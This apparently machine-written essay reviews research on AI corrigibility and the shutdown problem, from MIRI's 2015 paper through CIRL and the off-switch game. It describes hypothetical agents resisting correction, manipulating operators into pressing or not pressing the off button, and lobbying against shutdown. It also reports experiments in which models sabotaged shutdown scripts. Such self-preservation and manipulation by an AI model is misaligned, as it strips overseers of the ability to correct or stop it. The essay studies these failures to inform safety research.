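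An agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was disappointed, so that the programmers would press the button. If it knew that they would press the button on receiving what it considered very good news, it would have a reason to change their minds. So the corrected agent still tries to cause some presses and prevent others. "Corrigibility" compares this to "managing the news", a standard criticism of theories that recommend actions for what they indicate instead of what they cause. The paper expresses hope that a different way of handling hypothetical cases might solve the problem.

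Finally, the agent would accept a bet that pays 1 if nobody presses the button and costs 1,000 if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 50%, the bet loses 499.5 on average, but the agent accepts because it considers only the case in which it wins. Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the problem with the crane but also makes an agent take bad gambles.

In November 2021, during the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky, Soares listed three things that go wrong when people try to reconcile corrigibility with effective planning. Two of them are undesirable preferences and exploitably bad beliefs. For example, an AI might want to convince you to shut it down whenever it is scoring less than it could, or it might be willing to bet at unreasonable odds that nobody will shut it down.

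Soares also said that some designs aren't corrigible in the first place. He gave the example of an AI that destructively uploads your mind against your protests and then doesn't need to listen to your coworkers, because it can consult the upload. The closest case in the 2015 paper is an AI that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to learn what produces it. It would find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The agent that scores 0 for shutting down isn't corrigible either, and the one that builds the unstoppable crane isn't really corrigible.

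### "We failed"

Shah at first thought the paper was about imposing corrigibility from outside on a system that already had some other goal, and he wondered why nobody looked for a goal that was corrigible in itself. By 7 November he thought the paper had done roughly that, by checking whether corrigible behaviour could fit with expected utility maximisation.

Soares preferred to talk about a tension between corrigibility and useful patterns of optimisation. Shah asked whether the tension had been obvious from the start and the authors had wanted to show that it was deep. Soares answered that they had wanted to show it was "merely superficial", and added, "We failed." Shah, a bit confused, said that this sounded like his original description.

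The answer makes the result somewhat more convincing, since people who hope to find a solution have less reason to give up early. But Soares also recalled that the paper explored only one idea, Armstrong's. He said that MIRI had raised and rejected many others in that period, probably too late to include them. So readers of the paper can check only a small part of the evidence.

Yudkowsky said that the search had gone well beyond the paper. He said that nobody, including MIRI and the outsiders who came to its workshops, had found a generalisation of expected utility that described an AI with a safe off switch.

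How much this proves depends partly on how hard people looked. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a simple corrigible design exists. If a search like MIRI's had a one-in-five chance of finding such a design when one exists, its failure should lower your estimate only to about 44%. If that chance were four in five, your estimate should fall to about 17%.

The published failures are also better evidence than unrelated mistakes would be, because in each one the agent scores being shut down and carrying on with the same scale. If one outcome scores higher, the agent tries to bring it about. If a correction makes the scores equal, the agent ignores things that matter only after a shutdown, such as the crane. The single scale explains why successive patches fail, but it is part of what defines an expected utility maximiser.

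Yudkowsky knew that people would object to this. In his September conversation with Ngo, he said that perhaps the only way to teach someone why corrigibility is unnatural was to have them try to invent a shutdown button and show them how each attempt fails. But people have to do the exercise with expected utilities, he said, and they then decide to build a good optimiser that doesn't use them. He thought they were missing the fact that certain structures are what make any agent effective, whatever its formal description.

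He may be right, but his claim is about effective agents in general and needs its own argument. The button designs can't supply one, because they were built within the framework of utility maximisation. In 2015 he and his co-authors thought the eventual account of corrigible reasoning would quite likely look nothing like theirs, and that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation.

### The argument in 2025

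MIRI presented the evidence again in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Raemon (2025) reposted the main passages on the forum LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon, who had worked on the book's website, remembered a line in a draft that gave the technical intuitions from this research as the real reason for MIRI's particularly strong confidence, and thought the book should have included it.

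The new version presents the failures as a conversation with a programmer who keeps suggesting fixes. It adds that the workshops included mathematicians of several kinds, one of them a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. But MIRI accepts that this doesn't exhaust the subject, and that the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory. By that account, the 44% in the example above is closer to correct than the 17%.

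MIRI also explains why it would generalise from toy models. If some natural kind of AI let you correct your mistakes, it argues, you might hope to find a simple mathematical version of it in a small model, and real-world complications don't make the problem any easier. MIRI regrets having talked about shutdown, because that made people think the problem was narrower than it is. The real difficulty was to build an AI that takes one more yes-or-no answer from humans into its preferences, without removing the mechanism, manipulating people into giving an easy answer, or working out the answer in advance and then ignoring their protests.

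MIRI still calls corrigibility anti-natural. Developers could try to make an AI suspend parts of its problem-solving whenever they want to correct it, but MIRI expects such exceptions to be fragile. It thinks anyone who tries to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible is highly likely to fail at one or both.

In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one reader accepted that MIRI hadn't solved the problem, but pointed out that the 2015 paper considers only expected utility maximisers and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another compared the paper to VC dimension, an older measure of a model's complexity that would have led people to expect neural networks to fail by memorising their training data. This is a good reply to the point about toy models, because a problem can be harder in a simple model than in the real world if the model includes an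 obstacle that the real world lacks.

The same reader said a strong case would consist of perhaps twenty papers, each examining a different setting, weakening some assumption, proving what was impossible and listing every way around the proof. MIRI had one setting and some unpublished attempts. Someone else had come up with a fix after a few minutes' thought, then learned that it was Armstrong's indifference plus a known remedy for managing the news. This reader thought it completely solved the narrow problem of switching between two utility functions. The fix may well deal with the coin, but wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to build cranes that stop.

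MIRI also cited a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, as MIRI had long predicted. A critic replied that follow-up work had found that other models mostly didn't fail to do the same for lack of ability. The critic also thought that some well-known cases of models sabotaging a shutdown script happened because the models were confused about their instructions.

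*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the figures for that experiment. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

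Someone from Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, replied in the comments that confusion couldn't fully explain the resistance, because moving the instruction from the user's prompt to the developer's had increased it. Still, resistance that a clearer instruction can mostly remove isn't much like the resistance in the button designs, where the agent understands exactly what its programmers want and has a reason not to do it.

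### Having no preference

In the same discussion, someone asked the critics to describe a very intelligent system that isn't an expected utility maximiser and whose goals people can switch with a button. One answer was a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley.

In 2024 Thornley had proved a theorem that at first looks like good news for MIRI. As Thorstad explains, it concerns an agent that can prevent the pressing of a button, leave it alone or press it. Thornley doesn't assume that the agent gives every outcome a number. He makes six weaker assumptions:

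- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided between things it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.

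Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button isn't pressed will reliably prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause one. So the basic conflict isn't just a product of the mathematics of expected utility. But the theorem applies only to agents that have one of these preferences, and Thornley proposed building agents that have neither.

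An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two holidays, adding a free breakfast to one should make you prefer it. But you might be unable to rank a week in Rome against a week in the mountains, and still be unable to when Rome includes breakfast. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. The 2015 agent is indifferent between carrying on with a task worth 10 and shutting down, so if the task becomes worth 11, the agent needs a new correction to stay indifferent. Thornley's agent prefers 11 to 10, but has no preference between either of them and an early shutdown.

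In his design, the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Shutdown on Tuesday and shutdown on Friday give histories of different lengths, so the agent doesn't prefer either. Among histories that end on Tuesday, it can still prefer those in which it gets more done. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this approach, unlike some others, doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

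Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents along these lines, in work that Thorstad describes. The agents move around a grid collecting coins, and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. Their training is meant to make them choose at random between long and short games and do as well as they can in either. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game two. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin available gets the maximum score for both neutrality and usefulness, because the researchers measure usefulness against the best possible score for a game of that length. They found that the agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

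Thorstad objects to how much the agent gives up. In this example it collects 1.5 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent would always lengthen the game and collect 2. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time and would average 50.5. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness isn't the ordinary one. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because the agent is giving up the very gains that would otherwise give it a reason to resist shutdown.

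The design addresses the second and third requirements of 2015, because the agent has no incentive to prevent or cause a press of the button. But the agent on the grid still delays the end of the game half the time, and it isn't deferring to anyone. Thornley's statement of the problem also has no separate requirement about the machines an agent builds. Neutrality about length seems to give his agent no more reason to spend 0.1 on making the crane stop than the 2015 agent had. One commenter noted that incomplete preferences don't determine what an agent will choose. It also needs a decision rule, and only some rules will let people shut it down.

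Thorstad has a different objection to Thornley's theorem. A request to shut down suggests that something is about to go badly wrong, and an agent that respects what people want may prefer to comply once they have asked. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. Thorstad accepts that an AI won't always do what we want, but doesn't think this shows that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as his dog's occasional disobedience doesn't mean it will eat him. This is a fair point against anyone who takes the theorem to prove that disaster is likely. It is less useful to an engineer, who wants the button to work even if the attempt to make the AI care about people has failed.

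### Other designs

*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends the agent that scores 12 for shutting down. If such an AI can reach its own off button, it will simply press it. An AI that worked out how to escape human control would therefore turn itself off instead of doing harm, which would also warn its makers of what it could do. This design deliberately breaks the third requirement. The 2015 paper warned that such an AI would do something terrible to make people press the button, and Goldstein replies that the problem is not so serious. That is plausible while the AI can reach the button, but an AI that can't reach it has an incentive to do harm so that people will press it.

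A 2025 result supported MIRI's pessimism. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent observes only part of its surroundings and maximises the sum of a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It can turn itself off, after which it receives no reward. It can also tamper with its reward, permanently replacing it with one more than twice as large as any it could normally receive.

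That is an impossibility theorem, whereas the 2015 paper had only a series of failures. But it requires one reward function to work in every such environment, including those where tampering is this easy and benefits the agent this much. It also doesn't cover an agent that keeps several objectives separate instead of adding them into one reward.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, presenting a method for turning any goal into one that accepts updates. Some earlier proposals worked only if the AI was already trying to satisfy a human's preferences, or only if the model of the world left out the agent and its shutdown signal. The new method is meant to work even for an agent that knows it exists. A commenter on the 2025 restatement recommended a similar construction and named two assumptions behind it: that the AI really pursues its reward, and that it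 judges actions by what they cause. Under the second assumption, an agent would have no reason to build the arm that presses the button on tails. The first is harder to grant, because MIRI also doubts that training produces an AI that wants what its makers rewarded.

In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described building an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem, and cited the 2015 paper.

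## Could an AI pursue something other than outcomes?

The agents in the shutdown-button designs mostly evaluate outcomes, and they interfere with correction because it changes those outcomes. One response is to accept Yudkowsky's point and build an AI that also cares about something besides outcomes, such as doing what people tell it.

### Obedience and paperclips

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, on 5 September 2021, Ngo said that obedience was as plausible a rough goal for a mind as making paperclips. He expected that training an AI on a lot of data that rewarded obedience would make obedience a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. He admitted that people sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint that strong was a pretty good starting point.

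Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo meant an instinct for obedience as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness, which humans don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors couldn't have understood the concept of genetic fitness, so it made sense that evolution hadn't made them pursue it directly. An AI that has read millions of books is better placed, because it knows what obedience is, but it might not care about being obedient. Yudkowsky replied that if you optimise hard for one thing, you also get other things that were correlated with it in training.

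He also saw "basic structural reasons" why paperclips would be much easier to train than obedience, even if trainers could instil simple desires perfectly. The first was his argument from books of regulations, that in a complicated world a simple goal can replace a vast number of rules. He said people still write rules for bureaucrats because they don't trust a bureaucrat to reason honestly about a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and give the bureaucrat the resulting rules.

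This is a good argument against an AI that runs on a rule book. It is a much weaker argument against obedience, which is also a simple goal. "Do what the operators ask" is about as short as "make paperclips", and an obedient AI could still predict the results of its actions to work out how to do it. People also have as much reason to distrust a new AI as they have to distrust a bureaucrat, which is why they want it to be corrigible.

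Ngo narrowed his claim to an AI's high-level goals. He didn't see why goals about results should be more natural than goals about rules. He later described systems aimed at "producing plans with certain properties". One such property is that the plan leads to a lot of paperclips, but another might be that it leaves people able to stop it.

On 8 September Ngo asked what makes it hard to train a powerful search process with blind spots or "deontological overrides", meaning rules that take precedence over its goal. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence won't overlook a strategy we can see, but added that this probably wasn't quite what Ngo was asking. His answer doesn't address overrides, since an AI can see a strategy and still have a rule against using it.

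### Three positions and a correction

In November 2021, the alignment researcher Alex Turner published a proof that corrigibility causes trouble, at least in a small example, for an AI that cares only about where things end up. He wrote the post, "Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent", after looking for a formal analysis of Yudkowsky's claim and finding none. VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved one of the theorems that connect coherence with expected utility.

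Turner's agent moves between positions A, B and C for ten time steps, and its reward depends on where it ends up. After its first move, people correct it by installing instructions that make it end at A. It can prevent this only by using its first move to disable the correction, and then it can end at A, B or C.

The agent is sure to accept the correction only if the corrected ending is worth more to it than each of the other three. If you take any four values and assign them to the endings in every possible order, this is true in at most a quarter of cases. With a hundred positions instead of three, it is true in at most one case in 101. Engineers don't choose goals this way, so these fractions aren't the probability that a real AI would accept or resist correction. But they show why an agent with more options is less likely to want exactly what its makers want.

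People also want to be able to change their minds about where to send the agent. So Turner asked, *Does broad corrigibility imply VNM-incoherence?* A broadly corrigible agent accepts a correction to any position. Suppose positions A, B and C are worth 0, 5 and 10 to the agent, and its makers consider adding a bonus for ending up corrected.

| Final position | Not corrected | Corrected, no bonus | Corrected, bonus of 11 |
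|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 21 |

Without the bonus, the agent lets people send it to C but disables any correction that would take it to A or B. If only the position counts, the agent accepts every correction only when all positions are worth the same, which leaves it no reason to do anything in particular. With a bonus of 11, the worst ending with a correction is worth more than the best ending without one, so the agent never disables the correction. But if people were happy to leave it alone, it would manipulate them into correcting it. Turner's answer was therefore yes, except in the trivial case where every ending is worth the same.

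A reader thought the title understated this. Turner replied that he had worded it cautiously because he had proved the result only for this one environment. Koen Holtman, who has written several papers on corrigibility, objected that the proof covers only rewards that depend on the final state. Turner relayed a way around the result, in which the reward depends on the whole record of actions and observations and rules out the disabling action. The agent then does not block the correction and has no reason to cause it. Turner thought this seemed hacky because it picks out the bad action by hand, and manipulating people might still be as good for the agent as any other option.

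*Corrigibility Transformation* gives an example of how banning one action can fail. An AI gets nothing if it stops before finishing its task. As long as it can ignore requests to stop, ignoring them is never worse for it than obeying them. If its makers remove its ability to ignore requests, its best choice is to unplug the mechanism for stopping it.

In the comments on Turner's post, someone described an agent in a hallway that should go right when a switch reads R and left when it reads L. If you set the switch to R, then to L, then back to R, the agent passes the same spot several times while doing what you wanted at every moment. Judged only by its position, it is going in circles, like the trader with the apples and oranges, but this is a mistake only if the agent was trying to reach a particular place.

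### The customer who likes to see the waiter run

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made much the same point with an example about pizza in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). In an older version of Yudkowsky's circular trades, a customer keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and back again. The customer is wasting money if they care about which pizza they eat, but not if they are paying for the fun of making the waiter run to the kitchen.

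In Byrnes's terms, an agent has preferences over future states if it chooses between courses of action based on what the world will be like after they end, especially long after. Other preferences, like the customer's, can also depend on what happens along the way. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. A reader imagined a logbook that records every event, which would turn a preference about the past into a preference about what the logbook will contain. Byrnes replied that an AI would falsify the logbook if it could, which is ordinary goal-seeking. If nobody could falsify it, he said, the AI would in effect care about the events themselves.

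He suspected that preferences purely over future states are incompatible with corrigibility, because "being able to turn off the AI when we want to" doesn't describe any particular later state. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful AIs will need some preferences about the distant future, so he sketched a paperclip maximiser with both kinds of preference. It scores each plan on how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back much later.

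With invented scores out of 100 and equal weights, the choice might look like this:

| Plan | Paperclips | Humans remain in control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work openly and accept correction | 60 | 95 | 77.5 |
| Take over | 100 | 5 | 52.5 |
| Talk people out of ever objecting | 95 | 80 | 87.5 |

An AI that cared only about paperclips would take over. The average rules that out, but this AI still talks people out of objecting, because it counts doing so as only a small loss of control. Byrnes later suggested that the AI could also require a minimum score for control. A minimum of 90 would leave only the first plan, unless the AI thought of another way to talk people out of objecting and rated it at 91. The design therefore depends on how good the AI's concept of control is.

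Byrnes listed as an open problem what the AI should do in strange situations where its ideas stop making sense. He also wouldn't have bet his life that "the humans remain in control" is exactly what we want. He thought the AI could perhaps notice when the associations that make up an idea no longer hold, and then give the plan a lower score or ask a human, but he didn't claim that this solved the problem. He was more confident that the AI wouldn't plan to make itself incorrigible, since such a plan would score very badly on keeping humans in control, though it might still become incorrigible by accident.

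A reader objected that an AI given a detector for corrigible plans will make plans that fool the detector. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her idea of saving it is in her own head, and she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But she and her colleague Ahmed might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest. The example answers the worry about deliberate cheating but doesn't help with the third plan in the table, where the AI sincerely has a slightly wrong idea of control and searches hard enough to find a plan where the error matters.

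Yudkowsky's side has two general replies to designs like this one. The first is that the extra preference weakens the AI's planning. Byrnes agreed that an AI caring only about paperclips would make more of them. But an AI willing to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere to keep its factories from rusting is also more powerful than one that wants humans to flourish, and he didn't consider that a flaw in the second AI. His AI would still make long-term plans, invent things and debug its own code. Humans have preferences of both kinds, and they invented rocket engines. So this reply is strong only if the extra preference makes the AI much less powerful.

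The other reply is that training won't find such a design first. Yudkowsky had told Ngo on 8 September that very little is necessarily true of all possible designs, but that the first AGI people can build will probably work in certain easier, simpler ways. This argument applies directly to Byrnes's proposal, which doesn't include a reliable way of making an AI care about human control, but it doesn't prove that no such way exists.

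In the closing question session of 2 March 2022, Byrnes asked for any argument that his approach was fundamentally doomed, as opposed to dependent on solving lots of hard problems. Shah, Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano and Soares were all due to take part. No one who replied gave such an argument. One reader asked what corrigibility was. Another said that anyone who could safely specify "humans remain in control" would already have solved alignment, and might as well aim for something better. Byrnes answered that people should do that if they knew exactly what future they wanted and how to build an AI that wanted it too, but that they don't.

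### Planning for an imaginary world

An AI can care about the whole course of events and still be manipulative. In the comments on his post, Byrnes imagined someone whose first choice is not to press the off switch, whose second is to press it and have the AI turn off, and whose last is to press it and have the AI carry on. A reader pointed out that an AI with this ranking would try to keep the person from pressing the switch. The reader argued that the person wants it to be true that pressing the switch *would* turn the AI off, and that you can't tell whether it would just from a course of events in which nobody presses it.

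Holtman's approach, counterfactual planning, is based on what would happen in a world different from the real one. In an earlier simulation, an ordinary agent ran a factory for 25 time steps and could spend some of them lobbying people to delay pressing a button. It lobbied in 10 of the steps when its lobbying power was set to 2, and needed only 4 when the power was set to 5.

To remove this incentive, Holtman makes the agent plan with a false model of itself. A signal from the stop button actually makes the agent's software do nothing from then on, but in the model the software ignores the signal and keeps working. At each step, the agent works out which action would be best in this imaginary world and takes that action in the real one. Since the button has no effect in the imaginary world, the agent has no reason to lobby against it or to provoke anyone into pressing it.

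Yudkowsky asked Holtman to say plainly which condition of coherence he wanted to break. He said in advance that the design might not do what Holtman thought, might require too large a break to survive in a more intelligent AI, or might work if someone could magically create it, which would be a large advance since 2015. Holtman answered that his agent breaks the condition that it has an accurate model of its own computer. He considered this a very specific mistake, far less dangerous than believing that 2 + 2 = 5.

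In the same message, Yudkowsky pointed out that the 2015 agent neglects its own button. Holtman conceded that his basic agent has this fault too, and said that he looks for ways to fix it in his papers. So the false picture alone doesn't lead an agent to build a crane that stops.

Yudkowsky saw a deeper problem in that an exception like this would fail to carry over when the AI moved from safe tasks to dangerous ones. This is a strong objection to an exception that comes from training, but a weaker one here, because engineers would write the false part by hand. They could train a model of the outside world, even one that nobody can interpret, and put it inside a larger model that misdescribes the computer. Further training would improve the model of the outside world without changing the misdescription. But this works only if the planner is separate from what the AI has learned. If training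 produces the planner too, there is no obvious place to put the false part.

Another reader doubted that the method would still work once the AI examined itself. The reader argued that an AI unable to learn from what it saw would hardly be generally capable, and that one able to learn would remove the device or build a copy of itself without the mistake. Holtman replied that the designer can choose whether an agent uses its ability to model itself, and that no law of nature requires a useful AGI to have every human ability. He may be right that engineers could build a useful AGI that doesn't model itself, but it is less certain that they would choose to, since an AI that understands its own computer is also better at repairing and improving it.

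The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* uses a related idea. The AI predicts what reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving anything up. If it acts on those predictions, it gains nothing by putting effort into actually preventing the changes. According to the 2026 version of the paper, this does not reduce performance. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum post about the method, pointed out that it requires an AI that estimates the value of each action. The commenter thought it would be far from simple to apply the method to language models, which developers now mostly train by adjusting how likely they are to take each action.

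### One paperclip now or a hundred in a minute

Another approach is to make the AI short-sighted, which researchers call myopia. Byrnes remarked to a reader that instrumental convergence isn't much of a problem if an AI's goals are only 15 seconds in the future. In June 2022, a reader of "AGI Ruin" complained that Yudkowsky's links to failed attempts didn't include myopia, even though Evan Hubinger at MIRI was still working on it.

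The reader described a paperclip maximiser that would rather have one paperclip now than 100 in a minute. If it discounts every further minute at the same rate, it would rather have one paperclip now than 100⁶⁰, or 10¹²⁰, in an hour. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the maximiser would never give up a paperclip now to protect itself for the sake of making more in an hour, but it also wouldn't give one up for an hour's research, however useful the result.

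Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a myopic AGI is a weaker one, and asked which weaker pivotal act the reader meant to perform with it. This is the right question, because to reward the AI for each small step of a long project, people would have to know which steps were worth taking, and they want a powerful AI partly because they don't know this. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* identifies a similar trade-off, in which a more patient agent will give up more to control its shutdown button.

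Another reader thought that myopia would be hard to get at all. They argued that even a short-sighted agent that handles rocks will treat them as lasting objects, because that is the practical way to think about rocks. They expected the same to happen with goals, and predicted that the first thousand programs you found that think about the long term would also care about it. Someone objected that a myopic agent could know that a rock will last and not care. The reader conceded that this was possible but called it "very unnatural". The rock example explains why a short-sighted agent needs long-term beliefs, but not why it would need long-term aims, which was the point in dispute.

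### Later doubts

Turner has since added a warning to his post. He now thinks it is a mistake to assume that a reward function specifies an AI's goal, because rewards shape the AI during training but don't necessarily become its goal. The proof still holds, but it supports fewer conclusions about trained neural networks than it seemed to in 2021.

Byrnes has grown less hopeful too. In about 2025, a critic in the comments on *Consequentialism & corrigibility* told him that MIRI had probably tried a more concrete version of something very like his sketch, and that he should write his idea out mathematically. The critic seems to have been partly right, because the 2015 paper scores the agent's first action, its observation and its second action together, as another reader had already pointed out. MIRI therefore hadn't considered only final states. Byrnes said he deserved the correction, as he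 hadn't read the related paper on indifference.

He replied that nobody knows how to formalise an idea like "the humans remain in control". He compared it to "going to the football game", which covers what you do on the way, what happens there and what you expect afterwards. Human brains handle such ideas easily. He also said he meant the post as a rebuttal to the claim that this line of research is doomed, and that he didn't have a plan that would work. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. He added that he was somewhat more sceptical of this direction than two years earlier.

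Max Harms, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed about his research, thinks that corrigibility should be the AI's only goal and that combining it with others is a mistake.

In a later post, Byrnes set out arguments that might explain why Yudkowsky expects AIs to care purely about the future. Under one of these, which he called the internal competition argument, an AI with mixed preferences would reflect on itself and end up with only preferences about the future, unless somebody made a miraculous technical advance. His 2021 answer about self-modification wouldn't rule this out, because an AI could drift away from corrigibility without planning to. Some readers thought he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who in their view expects AIs to have preferences about how the whole universe unfolds, including the present. One of them suggested that Byrnes call what he was criticising "farfuturepumping" instead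 of "consequentialism".

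## Does an AI that is unsure what humans want accept correction?

Byrnes's sketch depends on giving an AI the idea of humans remaining in control, which nobody knows how to write down. Another approach avoids this problem by making the AI's goal whatever people want. The AI starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from what they do. Such an AI seems to have a good reason to stop when someone tells it to, because the order is evidence that it has misunderstood what people want. On 6 November 2021, Shah brought up a design of this kind to explain why he wasn't convinced that corrigibility is anti-natural.

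### Coffee, paperclips and staples

The design is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions. But a robot that watched you make coffee and adopted your goal would want coffee for itself. A CIRL robot is meant to learn that you want coffee and help you get it.

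"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" defines CIRL as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on something only the human knows, such as how much the human likes coffee. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility, called a prior, and updates it as the game goes on. Because they share a reward, both players gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, so no one has to make teaching or learning a separate goal.

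"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1, but starts out thinking that a paperclip is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. A human working alone would make two paperclips. If the human does that here, and the robot assumes the human is simply making whatever is worth most, it concludes that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot learns that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human therefore does better overall by making one of each, even though those two items are worth 0.04 less than two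 paperclips.

The robot that makes 90 paperclips reasons correctly from what it saw, but it goes wrong because it has the wrong model of how this human's preferences lead to actions.

### When is it worth asking?

The same researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An AI considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to switch the AI off. The AI wants to do what is best for the human, who knows how good the action is.

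Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers, the human allows a good action and switches the AI off before a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with an outcome worth 0. They compared this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

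The agent in MIRI's 2015 paper needed a special correction to make it indifferent to its button. The AI that is unsure what humans want has a reason to keep its switch working, because a press is evidence about its goal. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, a press would give the AI no information. Deferring would then be worth 1, compared with 2 for acting without asking, so the AI would not defer.

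Real people are somewhere in between. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers an action that is either good or bad and a human the AI can't always trust to be rational. In the present example, let *p* be the probability that the action is good and *e* the probability that the human makes the wrong choice. Deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and going ahead is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so deferring is better only when 1 − *p* is greater than *e*, which means the AI must think it is more likely to be wrong than the human is.

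| AI's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Go ahead | Switch itself off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 96% | 5% | 9.2 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |

With a human who errs 5% of the time, the AI stops deferring once it is more than 95% sure that its action is good. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, it would still stop, but only once it was about 99.95% sure. An AI that gives disasters more weight therefore defers for much longer.

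An AI that is unsure what humans want should accept correction sometimes, but not always. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. However, a very capable AI might come to regard all humans, like the toddler, as unfit to control its off switch.

### Two replies to Shah

In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Shah offered CIRL as an example of a goal that is corrigible, in a certain sense, without anyone imposing corrigibility from outside. He didn't claim that it solves the problem. He agreed that the AI would eventually stop asking questions and accepting corrections, but he didn't see why it wouldn't have learned by then to do what people actually wanted.

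Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows of, or will find, a prior that would let such an AI infer what we truly want from its observations. The AI needs to know how people's wants lead to their behaviour, including their mistakes. If it gets this wrong, more observations may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. Shah had already mentioned this risk, but considered it separate from whether corrigibility is anti-natural.

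Yudkowsky's other reply addressed the example more directly. He said that an AI with the right prior wouldn't need to be corrigible. It would become superintelligent, observe everything and do what was good. It wouldn't listen when you said no or let you shut it down, but by hypothesis that would be fine. On this argument, CIRL isn't a counterexample to the claim that corrigibility is anti-natural.

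This seems right. A CIRL agent lets you correct its guesses, but it has no reason to let you correct the rule it uses to interpret you. If that rule is mistaken, the agent will treat your protests as more data and interpret them by the same rule.

Shah pointed out that the AI wouldn't start out superintelligent. He said it would spend a lot of time asking people what they preferred, focusing on the most valuable questions, and would be very careful about anything irreversible. Yudkowsky added that it would also make itself smarter as fast as possible. He said that he isn't corrigible, yet he would do all of this himself if he woke up in an alien world.

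Shah thought the motives were different, because Yudkowsky would be trying not to get killed by the aliens, whereas the AI would want to help the human. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would want to carry out the "True Utility Function", which it might suspect early on had something to do with helping humans. He said it would ask questions because human behaviour is evidence about that function. Shah agreed that this description was more accurate.

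To show how a CIRL agent's interests could diverge from ours, Yudkowsky imagined a weak one grabbing the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff. If it can only save the person or let them fall, almost any plausible guess about what humans want favours saving them. He compared this to people eating healthily before ice cream existed. A stronger agent has many more options, and the one it prefers might have nothing to do with people. He thought that even a weak agent, if it reflected enough, could realise that its interests matched ours only in the short term.

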